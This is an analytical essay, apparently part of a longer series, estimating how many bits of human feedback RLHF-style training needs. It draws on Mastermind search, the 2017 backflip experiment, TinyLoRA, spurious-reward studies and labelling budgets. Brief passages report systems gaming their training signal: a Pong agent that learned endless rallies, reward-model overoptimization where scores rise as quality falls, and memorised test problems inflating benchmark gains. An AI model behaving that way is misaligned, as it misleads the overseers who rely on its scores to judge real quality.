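Rankings lose little compared with exact scores when the search is for a hidden code of n zeros and ones and each guess is scored by its number of correct digits. With exact scores, the number of guesses needed grows in proportion to n/log n. Doerr and Winzen found a method that achieves the same growth rate with rankings alone. The task is equivalent to a version of the board game Mastermind in which the opponent only ranks the guesses made so far.

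The loss is much larger if the digits have different weights, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An exact score then shows which weights the guess earned, because every combination gives a different total. A learner that doesn't know which position has which weight can still find the code in at most $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 2$ guesses. With rankings, the number of guesses grows in proportion to n, because comparing two codes shows only which one is right at the heaviest position where they differ. For a code of a thousand digits, a learner with exact scores needs at most 12 guesses. A learner with only rankings can change one digit at a time and keep each improvement, which takes up to 1,001 guesses. At ten hours per guess, that is about 10,000 hours, compared with 120 for exact scores.

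This advantage depends on scores far more precise than people can give. Kluver and colleagues measured less than one bit per rating in the data they studied, whereas a score that distinguishes every combination of a thousand binary digits has a thousand label bits. The order of a human evaluator's scores probably contains most of the information in them.

### When all wrong codes are equally bad

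The comparison method works because a code with one correct digit is better than a code with none. If the evaluator could see only whether the whole code opens the lock, any two wrong codes would tie.

Comparing two codes now reveals no more than testing each one separately. A ranking of fourteen codes still has 36 label bits, but it either puts the right code first or leaves all fourteen tied. It yields about 50 billionths of a useful bit, the same as fourteen separate verdicts of "right" or "wrong". Ranking therefore doesn't shorten the search, which still takes an average of five billion attempts and 5.7 million years.

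Forbidding ties would make matters worse. An evaluator who has to rank fourteen equally bad codes may favour round numbers or familiar dates, and the reward model will learn to predict those preferences. It may predict them very accurately without bringing the search any closer to the correct code.

A more realistic problem could lie between these two extremes. Doerr describes "jump" functions, in which scores improve with the number of correct digits until the search gets close to the target, then drop to zero for everything except the target. If codes with up to seven correct digits are ranked properly, but codes with eight or nine look as bad as codes with none, a learner that only moves to better codes will get stuck at seven. If it doesn't know which seven are correct, it has 87,480 ways to change three digits, and trying half of them would take about 50 years.

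The learner that compared codes differing in one digit would almost always avoid this trap. It works out each digit separately from codes that are mostly wrong, then combines the results, so it never needs to see a code with eight correct digits. Rankings of poor outputs can therefore lead to an excellent one without any good intermediate steps, provided that the learner correctly assumes how the parts combine. A reward model also has to extrapolate from poor outputs to excellent ones, but it has to learn how the parts combine from the rankings themselves.

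### The backflip experiment

The experiment that jsteinhardt cited as evidence that comparisons make learning feasible comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, an evaluator watched two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The evaluator could also say that the clips were equally good or impossible to compare.

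After the researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. In the main experiments, on existing robot tasks and video games, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes this as "900 bits of feedback", or one bit per comparison. Each comparison had four possible answers, so there could be as many as 1,800 label bits, but there were probably fewer than 900 useful bits. The learning algorithm assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, which would make even an obvious choice wrong 5% of the time. If that assumption was accurate, each choice between two clips supplied at most 0.71 useful bits, or about 640 in total. These figures don't show how rare backflips were at the start, because the counting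 bound gives only the minimum feedback for a given base rate, and a search may use far more.

The robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The evaluator saw at most one hour of clips, so the reward model had to score the rest.

The backflip used 900 comparisons, just under the low end of jsteinhardt's range of 1,000 to 100,000 bits. If each judgment took ten hours, 900 of them would take 9,000 hours, or four and a half working years. If every comparison involved two new outputs, they would take 18,000 hours, or nine working years.

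Hiring nine people would not necessarily reduce the nine years to one, because evaluators need to compare some of the outputs the system produces after it has learned from their earlier answers. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

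The number of comparisons needed also depends on the learner. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) tested the 2017 method with 350 comparisons. The robot was meant to do as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and it managed one. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper to do double backflips with 300 comparisons. Its reward model used earlier parts of a clip, so it could track the number of rotations. A reward model that scored each moment in isolation failed on the same task. Choosing a model that suited the task seems to have mattered more than collecting extra comparisons. Still, even 300 comparisons would take 6,000 hours if each required reading two new plans that took ten hours apiece.

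Backflips are also unusually easy to improve gradually. As a check, the OpenAI team spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which takes only a few lines of code. Among other things, it multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grows with its height. A robot that tips backwards a little faster scores higher, long before it can complete a flip. Such progress is visible within a second or two, so the evaluators could work from short clips. A ten-minute excerpt from a research plan, by contrast, may give no sign of whether the whole plan would work.

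### Hash functions and P versus NP

A hash function turns an input, such as a password, into a scrambled string. Its designers try to make the string change unpredictably when one character of the input changes. If the lock stores a hash of the ten-digit code, anyone can rank wrong codes by how closely their hashes resemble the stored one. The ranking would have no ties or errors, but it wouldn't help anyone find the code, because codes with similar hashes are no more likely than others to have correct digits. This supports habryka's claim that recognising an answer does not always make it possible to find one.

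But a hash would not protect a ten-digit code, because a computer that checks a million codes per second could try all ten billion in under three hours. Long passwords are safe because there are too many possibilities even at that speed. Whether a short code is safe depends on how long each check takes, which is a millionth of a second for the computer and ten hours for an expert. Hash functions are also a special case, because their designers deliberately removed the patterns that a search could use. Nobody has removed such patterns from plans for curing cancer, although those plans may still be hard to search.

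The analogy with P versus NP is weaker because, as jsteinhardt pointed out, it concerns computation, while the sampling objection concerned feedback. In an example from Doerr, a learner has to find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But the learner needs few evaluations, because it can ask about each pair of people, work out the largest group by itself, and submit the answer. For 100 people, this takes at most 4,951 evaluations.

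The calculation after the last question may take an impractical amount of time in a large network, but the evaluator doesn't have to take part in it. By contrast, guessing the code from only "right" or "wrong" answers requires almost no computation but an enormous number of evaluations. So NP-hardness does not show that rankings contain too little information. At ten hours each, though, 4,951 evaluations would take 25 working years, so even a search that is efficient by the standards of this theory could take human evaluators too long.

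### Can the evaluator see progress?

jsteinhardt's claim about most machine-learning problems rested on the success of neural network training and on the many techniques that researchers have for problems with sparse rewards. This is often summarised by saying that most such problems have usable gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change a network's parameters so that its score improves.

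A reward model always provides this kind of gradient, even in the version of the code problem where all wrong codes tie. Following the gradient raises the reward model's score, but it raises true quality only if the evaluator's preferences among bad outputs are related to what makes an output good. The success of neural network training is strong evidence that a system can improve a well-chosen score, but much weaker evidence that people can supply such a score for every task.

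Human rankings can sometimes guide a search better than the task's own score. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to pass other cars, which almost never happens by accident. Christiano and colleagues found that systems struggled to learn the game from its score or from comparisons generated automatically from that score. Human evaluators, however, tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, and the system trained on their choices did better than the one trained on the score.

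On another game, Q*bert, human comparisons did not get the system past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the short clips may have been confusing to judge. They used the same method and kind of feedback for both games, so the contrast favours neither side of the general argument, but comparisons helped where evaluators could recognise progress.

Machine learning's past successes may also be a biased sample. As habryka argued, they come from problems that turned out to be easy enough to solve, while a great many tasks with recognisable solutions remained unsolved.

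Even a successful search may not help with the next request. As habryka noted, a system that is right once in a billion attempts can produce an answer if it runs a billion times, but this takes a billion times as much computation. Training is supposed to do that computation once so that later answers need little. This worked for the backflip because the robot kept the skill. It would not work for the codes if each lock had a different random secret, since fifty comparisons on one lock would teach the learner nothing about the next. Plans for different diseases presumably have more in common than random codes do, but how much ranking plans for one disease would improve plans for others is an empirical question.

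### The weak go player

For habryka's go program, the gap between winning 0.001% of games and winning 50% is $\log_2(50{,}000) = 15.6$ bits, but how hard the program is to improve depends on why it loses. Suppose it makes 100 moves per game, each move is independently sound with the same probability, and it wins only if all of them are sound. To win 0.001% of games, it must then play sound moves 89.1% of the time, and to win 50%, 99.3% of the time. Reducing mistakes from about one move in nine to one in 145 is a substantial improvement, but the program already plays mostly good moves. Comparing individual moves could reinforce the good ones, and each correction would help in many future games.

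Alternatively, the program might be unable to recognise some pattern on the board that decides almost every game against an expert, and so win only when the expert blunders. This is the structural cause habryka had in mind. The program would then play no better in the games it won than in the games it lost, and training on the wins would reinforce whatever moves it happened to make when the expert blundered.

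The same thing can happen with the ten-digit code. A learner that never submits a 7 cannot find any code that contains one, which rules out 65% of all codes. Its base rate for those codes is zero, and multiplying zero by $2^N$ still gives zero, however many comparisons the learner receives. But the feedback would reveal the problem, because if the other nine digits all tie in some position, the correct digit there must be 7. A learner that can start submitting 7s will then recover. Rankings can therefore help correct some structural failures, but only if the system can produce something new in response to the evidence.

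### How much one bit can unlock

John Wentworth, who argued in the original conversation that most effective plans would be dangerous, later asked a more general question in *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* He conjectured that a system can gain at most k bits of control over the outcome by observing k more bits about its environment. He measured control by how much someone could learn about the system's goal from the result.

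Wentworth disproved the conjecture with a counterexample in which a channel can carry a million-bit message but is protected by a random 50-bit password. A system that has to guess the password succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$, so it transmits about a billionth of a bit on average, while a system that knows the password transmits the full million. Fifty bits of observation therefore add far more than fifty bits of control. Wentworth suspected that each further bit of observation might at most roughly double the amount of control, but left the exact limit open.

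This is compatible with the counting bound. Learning the password raises the chance of getting through from $2^{-50}$ to certainty, exactly the factor of $2^{50}$ that fifty bits allow. The system already had the million-bit message and lacked only the password, so the message gives it no new information.

A follow-up by the user dr_s, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), works out what else the system has to know. It models the world as a string of bits that changes according to fixed rules, and finds no limit to how much control a single observed bit can unlock. But the world must already contain something like a lock, and the system must know the rules that make it work. Written out in full, those rules take more bits than the control they provide. Regular rules can be written much more briefly. In one construction, a rule for swapping a thousand pairs of bits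 in a world of about a million bits takes 80,000 bits to write out pair by pair, but only about 90 as a loop.

Regularity plays the same role in the ten-digit code, where the learner needs few comparisons because it can use the fact that each digit contributes separately to the score. Human feedback can work like a password if the system already represents in detail what its evaluators want and the feedback only has to make it act on that information. Otherwise, the evaluators also have to supply that information through their feedback.

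## How many bits a pretrained model needs

The 33-bit figure applies to plans drawn at random, and pretraining can greatly raise the base rate. For example, the answer key to a school problem about wind pressure on a sail gives a wind speed of 12.8 miles per hour. A program that picked at random from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 100.0 would hit that answer one time in a thousand, so singling it out would take ten bits. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, drew 128 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained on mathematics. The model gave 12.8 in 6.3% of them, so singling out that answer would take only four bits. In another 57.8% it gave 12.7, which is more accurate than the key's answer and would take less than one bit to single out.

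Training a model is harder than picking one answer, because the model must also do well on requests nobody has judged. The base rate on one problem doesn't show how much the model must change to do that.

### The smallest change that works

One way to measure the change is to ask how short a file could turn the pretrained model into one that behaves as wanted. If M is the pretrained model and M + u is the model after someone applies the file u, the description length of a behaviour is

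$$L = \min\{\text{length of } u \text{ in bits} : M + u \text{ shows the behaviour}\}$$

This length depends on M. A model trained on a lot of French needs only a few words of instruction to answer in French, while one trained on none would need a dictionary and a grammar.

A file of L bits has at most $2^L$ possible contents, so it can't hold more than L bits about what evaluators want, however much feedback went into making it. Someone who already knew the right file could supply the behaviour with L bits. The length of any working file that researchers find is therefore an upper limit on the description length, though a shorter file may exist. This doesn't limit how much feedback is needed to find the file. The ten-digit code was only 33.2 bits long, but finding it from verdicts of "right" or "wrong" took billions of attempts.

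### Thirteen parameters

Developers often train a small add-on instead of the whole network. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each of the network's weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes. Even the smallest LoRA for a model with eight billion parameters has about three million. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the add-on much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

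$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which all layers can share, so the whole update can be as small as a single number.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school word problems, and rewarded it only when its final answer was correct. With 13 trained parameters, it solved 91% of the test problems. At 16 bits per parameter, that update is 208 bits, the size of 26 characters of plain text. jsteinhardt's range is 1,000 to 100,000 bits, so the update is about a fifth of the low end. Training a single parameter, or 16 bits, raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

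The effect of the 208-bit update on GSM8K is unclear. The paper's text gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76%, but the results table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model in the same family, so the gain could be 15 points or less than four. Results on harder problems are more informative. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. The 208-bit update produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and an update of 196 parameters (3,136 bits) produced 87%. The scores before training and after full training come from an earlier study, so differences in set-up may explain part of these gains.

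The file also leaves out some choices that the researchers made by experiment, such as how many directions of W to keep. These choices probably add a few bits. The random matrices add none, because nobody chose them with mathematics in mind.

The number of trained parameters needed varied widely between models. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered only 29% of its possible gain with 16 trained parameters. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same score, and one Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters, or 8,000 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training only had to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

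### How much feedback it took to find the change

The GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times and sampled four solutions to each, which makes 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each. A person who took ten hours to judge each solution would have needed 450 working years. The final update could retain only 208 bits, less than 0.3% of the 90,000-bit maximum. This supports reading jsteinhardt's range as an estimate of the feedback supplied, because 90,000 is near the top of the range, while the 208-bit change to the model is below it.

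Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, explains why each attempt supplies so little. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, the kind of reinforcement learning that most developers use on language models, each attempt changes the parameters by

$$G = S \times A$$

S is the direction that would make the attempt more likely, and the learner can compute it from its own output. A, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward. Only A depends on what the evaluator wants, so the update can't contain more information about what the evaluator wants than A does. If A can take B different values, the limit is $\log_2 B$ bits per attempt, regardless of model size or output length.

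The company tested a consequence of this in one run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits. If that is all there is to learn, a LoRA with three million parameters should have ample room for it, and it did learn as well as full training. The researchers used Llama for this run because Qwen's developers had deliberately included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

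| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Smallest Qwen update that recovered about two-thirds of the gain | 208 |
| Qwen update that recovered 87% of the gain | 3,136 |
| Llama update that reached 85% on GSM8K | 8,000 |
| Rewards in the GSM8K run | at most 90,000 |
| Rewards in the Llama run with LoRA | at most 320,000 |
| Rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model | at most 5.3 million |

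Thinking Machines cautions that the figure of one bit per attempt may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A system that also learned to predict its surroundings could get more information from each attempt.

The limit also applies to reward models, because their scores can't contain more information about the particular people who gave the feedback than those people's answers did.

### One problem and its answer

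The sail problem came from an experiment that used almost no human input. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. The best choice of problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

The run used only one problem, the sail problem, but at 1,024 attempts per training step, the model had attempted it nearly two million times by the step at which it scored highest on MATH500. A computer worked out every reward from the same answer. Given the rule that a matching answer earns the reward, all those rewards add only the answer itself, 12.8, which is worth about four bits. Choosing one problem out of 1,209 adds at most ten more. The choice mattered less than one might expect, since 12 of the 14 problems that the researchers tried separately raised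 the score by at least 28 points. All of these results are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best score reached during each run.

A further test suggests that even the four bits were not responsible for most of the gain. The training included a small bonus for variety, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more possible words. The researchers tried removing parts of the training and changing the answer in the key:

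| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Variety bonus only, no rewards | 63.4% |
| Rewards for 12.8, no variety bonus | 71.8% |
| Full method, rewards for 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Full method, rewards for 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| Full method, rewards for 929725 (wrong, and the model never reached it reliably) | 64.4% |

The variety bonus raised the score by 27 points without any information about right answers. The bonus alone and the rewards alone each produced most of the full gain, so they probably corrected the same fault. Wang and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the format of the answers. On one test problem, for instance, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. Rewarding a wrong answer the model could reach did worse than rewarding one it could not, which makes sense if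 the model learned something false from the first and nothing from the second.

The same approach helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less. Its score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems. More problems didn't help here either, so the small gain was not due to a shortage of examples.

### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained models with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The survey also reports that Llama and OLMo2, an openly documented model, improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics contest.

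A random reward supplies no useful bits, so something else must explain the gain. One possible explanation is clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of each word. Random rewards push a model in all directions, and those pushes should cancel out, but clipping may leave a slight bias towards what the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, which happens to suit these problems.

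Another possible explanation is memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training experiment with random rewards and attributed Qwen's gains to memorised test problems and answer format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers that seem to switch the network from reasoning to recall. However, its tests assumed that problems the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked, which is part of what it set out to show.

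*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that leaked data doesn't explain its results, because none of its training datasets is among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses leaks of the training problems more than leaks of the test problems. The paper argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the variety of the model's outputs, which would fit the effect of the variety bonus on the sail problem. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a third group of researchers found that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that stronger models outside the Qwen family also gain. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the cause is still unsettled.

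Whatever the cause, a higher score doesn't show that feedback supplied much information. The same caution applies to the 13-parameter result, which used a Qwen model and mostly older benchmarks. The update is 208 bits long, but part of the gain may come from tidier answers. Training the same 13 parameters on random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on the answer key.

### The dispute over information per hour

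Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token (a word or part of a word). Ord estimated that each correction provides at most 16 bits of information at the start and about three bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one reward, and Ord guessed that the figure is about a million for long software tasks. He concluded that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

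A reward yields its full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. For a problem with one right answer, the gap between hearing a verdict and seeing the answer widens quickly as success becomes rarer:

| Success rate | Average bits from "right" or "wrong" | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 13.3 |

Pretraining therefore reduces the number of bits that feedback has to supply. It also raises the success rate, which increases the number of bits that each verdict supplies.

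One reply, which Ord acknowledges, is that bits differ in value. Much of what pretraining offers is trivia, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Morris and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they trained 13 parameters, accuracy reached 91% if they rewarded correct answers and 83% if they had the model imitate written solutions. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. They think imitation makes a model store every detail of a solution, relevant or not, and that a tiny update has no room for all of it. The comparison is imperfect because the model didn't write the solutions it imitated, and imitating its own correct solutions might have worked better.

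Developers can also give partial credit, which lets each attempt supply more than one bit. Ord acknowledges this but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Similarly, Kluver and colleagues found that people's ratings carried no more information when the scale had more than six grades.

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, why has it worked so well? Ord guesses that it produces deep skill in the tasks developers choose, but not the broad, unplanned gains that came from pretraining. The single-problem experiments fit this only partly. After training on one geometry problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 48.0% to 55.8% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from one well-chosen mathematics problem. Yet training on all 1,209 problems lowered the ARC-Easy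 score to 42.2%. Broad gains from a single problem are easier to explain if training brought out skills the model already had than if it added new knowledge, because four bits are too few to teach a model chemistry.

Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that a model needs 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to improve as much as it would with 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data behind such estimates are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. This exchange is about the cost of performance and doesn't affect the argument about information.

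### Missing skills and disputed values

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics with checkable answers, on models that could already solve many of the problems. Morris and colleagues say their results may not carry over to science or creative writing. If a model never succeeds, every reward is zero, so the model has no difference between attempts to learn from. One of the 14 problems in the single-problem experiment was too hard for the model to solve in training. That run still gained nine points, but the model got almost no rewards, so the gain can't have come from learning the answer. Teaching a model a missing skill would require supplying the method, perhaps by demonstration or written explanation, and 208 bits may be far too few for that.

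Planning a cure for cancer probably requires both abilities a pretrained model already has and some it lacks. The model has read the medical literature and can write a plausible trial protocol, so feedback may only have to select among things it can already do. But if a cure depends on an idea that nobody has had, the model's base rate of producing it could be close to zero, and we can't estimate that rate from success at school mathematics.

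A 208-bit update for arithmetic is not evidence against Wentworth's claim, in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, that human values take a great many bits to specify. If a model could already act reliably on any of a thousand moral outlooks, feedback would need only ten bits to select one. But the experiments with Qwen and Llama don't test whether a model represents any such outlook accurately enough for feedback to select it. Evaluators who disagree about values would also select different outlooks, whereas the answer key for arithmetic is the same for everyone.

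## What labelling budgets buy, and how to stretch them

A computer can check answers to school arithmetic problems at almost no cost, but for most other requests developers have to pay people to read the outputs. Several developers have published enough detail to work out how many bits of information they bought, and how many the same money would buy if each output took ten hours to judge.

### What projects have paid for

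In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. They ranked several at once to collect comparisons faster. Each ranking supplies 4.6 to 18.5 label bits, so the dataset has between 150,000 and 610,000 label bits in total.

Meta chose pairs instead. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on its language model of that name, pairs allowed a wider variety of prompts. Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons and marked on a four-point scale how much better the chosen output was. Each comparison therefore had eight possible answers, or three label bits. The text in an average comparison would take about three minutes to read.

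More recent datasets are better documented but smaller. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, another Meta dataset, with 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in five countries. For each choice, an annotator picked the best of four responses. Meta paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Zhang and colleagues call it the largest open multilingual preference dataset. Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer series the largest recent human preference data released for models. The companies with the most advanced models may have far more, but Lambert notes that nobody outside them knows how much of their preference data comes from people.

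*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced a dataset of outputs that take longer to evaluate. Users of the website Arena asked for a web page, tried two versions built by AI agents, and voted for one. The researchers kept 6,858 votes, all from users who had spent one to ten minutes on the pages. Comparisons in the 2017 robot experiments took three to five seconds each.

| Dataset | Judgments | Outputs in each | Label bits | Reading time at ten hours per output |
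|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 | 4 to 9 | 150,000–610,000 | 660–1,500 person-years |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 | 2 | up to 4.3 million | 14,200 person-years |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 4 | 467,000 | 4,700 person-years |
| Arena web pages (2026) | 6,858 | 2 | 6,900 | 69 person-years |

Prices for comparison data are published less often than dataset sizes. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000. The vendor delivers the comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer often has to throw out much of the early work because its quality is poor. Larger contracts cost millions of dollars, and some of the data never contributes to a finished model.

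### The same budget at ten hours per output

Community Alignment is the dataset whose cost is easiest to estimate, because its size and pay rates are public. If each choice took five minutes, which is a guess, the annotators worked 19,400 hours, or about ten person-years, and earned between $540,000 and $1.75 million. They produced 467,000 label bits, or 24 per hour at that pace.

If each response had taken ten hours to judge, every choice would have taken 40 hours. The same dataset would have required 9.3 million hours of work and cost between $260 million and $840 million. Each of the 3,603 annotators would have had to work full time for about 16 months.

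Alternatively, the developers could have kept to 19,400 hours and accepted fewer judgments:

| What evaluators do | Judgments in 19,400 hours | Label bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of four | 486 | 970 |
| Rank four | 486 | 2,200 |
| Rank fourteen | 139 | 5,000 |

Ten person-years therefore reaches the bottom of jsteinhardt's range of 1,000 to 100,000 bits, if we count label bits rather than useful bits. At Meta's pay rates, and with nothing going to the vendor, Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy between 280 and 890 comparisons of two new plans, fewer than the 900 comparisons the backflip took.

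AI systems can now produce outputs of this size. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is as far as its current tasks can measure reliably. Checking a piece of work can take much less time than doing it, but a system that does two days' work at a time can easily produce something that takes an expert a day to judge.

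### Reusing each judgment

The most common way to stretch a budget is to let a reward model score outputs that nobody has read. OpenAI used its reward model to train InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Reading one output per prompt, at ten hours each, would have taken people 155 working years.

Meta also used its reward models to select outputs. Llama 2 generated several responses to a prompt, and Meta trained it to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. Picking the best of 100 responses supplies 6.6 selection bits for each prompt without people having to read any more responses. Those bits help only if the reward model's scores match evaluators' judgments of which response is best, and pushing the selection too far leads to overoptimization, where scores keep rising while quality falls.

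On new pairs from Meta's own data, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice 63% of the time. Its accuracy was 81% when the annotator had called the difference significant, and 55% when the annotator had called it negligible or was unsure. Some of the mismatches on close pairs were probably annotators' mistakes.

Reward models also go out of date as the system's outputs change, and *Llama 2* warns that their accuracy can fall quickly. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week, using outputs from the latest versions of the system. Lambert counts 14 rounds, so each round averaged about 100,000 comparisons. If evaluators spent ten hours on each output, each round would take 1,000 person-years. A team with a smaller budget would have to update its reward model less often, or train the system more cautiously between updates.

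Reward models may not need so many comparisons. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on portions of four public datasets. Doubling the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on the dataset that gained most, and larger models gained less than smaller ones. On RewardBench, a more general test, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, 10,000 examples from one dataset did better than 140,000 from another. Meta, by contrast, combined its own comparisons with public ones, for a total of 2.9 million, and found that accuracy on its own data was still improving. These results are compatible if extra comparisons mainly improve a reward model's accuracy on the kinds of output they contain.

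Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the labels at random. A label that is wrong this often carries at most 0.12 bits, yet the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The upper end suggests that these datasets contain a lot of repetition. The lower end could be close to guessing, which is right half the time. If the best accuracy was 65%, for example, 79% of it is only 51%.

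### Choosing which outputs to compare

If many comparisons repeat what the learner already knows, it can save money by asking only those that would tell it something. This is called active selection. Let p be the learner's estimate of the probability that the evaluator will prefer output A to output B. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, rate the value of a comparison by how uncertain its result is:

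$$\text{gain} \propto H(p) \approx p(1-p)$$

The approximation has the same shape as H(p). It is highest when p is 50% and zero when the learner is certain of the answer. Its scale is different, but that doesn't matter for choosing among comparisons.

They tested this rule in a simulation with 100 items, each with a hidden score. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows the format of a Swiss chess tournament, in which players with similar results meet in each round, but it pairs items by expected gain. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average to estimate the hidden scores. A Bradley–Terry model that learned from random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, so active selection saved about 86% of the comparisons. Swiss InfoGain beat the alternatives at most of the budgets tested, which ranged from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. Above about 15,000, comparing every item with every other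 and counting wins gave better results.

The saving is less certain at small budgets. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that in a separate test, Swiss InfoGain used about 550 comparisons, a ninth of the 4,950 possible pairs, and beat methods that compared every pair. This is hard to reconcile with their later figure of up to 2,500 comparisons, about half of the pairs, for the same method and number of items. The test also used no human evaluators, only a simulated one that followed a formula very close to the one the method assumes.

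When each output takes ten hours to read, cutting comparisons saves proportionally less time, because an evaluator still has to spend 1,000 hours reading all 100 items. If each comparison then takes fifteen minutes, cutting the number from 17,500 to 2,500 reduces comparison time from 4,375 hours to 625. Total time falls from 5,375 hours to 1,625, so making one-seventh as many comparisons still takes about a third of the time. To save more, the learner has to select only some of the outputs for people to read.

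The rule also has a flaw. It gives the highest rating to a comparison of two outputs that the learner knows to be equally good, although the evaluator's answer would be random. The exact expected gain subtracts that randomness:

$$\text{expected gain} = H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p)}$$

The bars mark averages over the reward models that fit the evidence so far. H(p̄) is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer, and the other term is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what the evaluator wanted. Suppose every plausible reward model gives A a 50% chance. The expected gain is then zero, although p(1 − p) is at its maximum. If half of the models give A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the expected gain is 0.53 bits because the evaluator's answer helps show which half is right.

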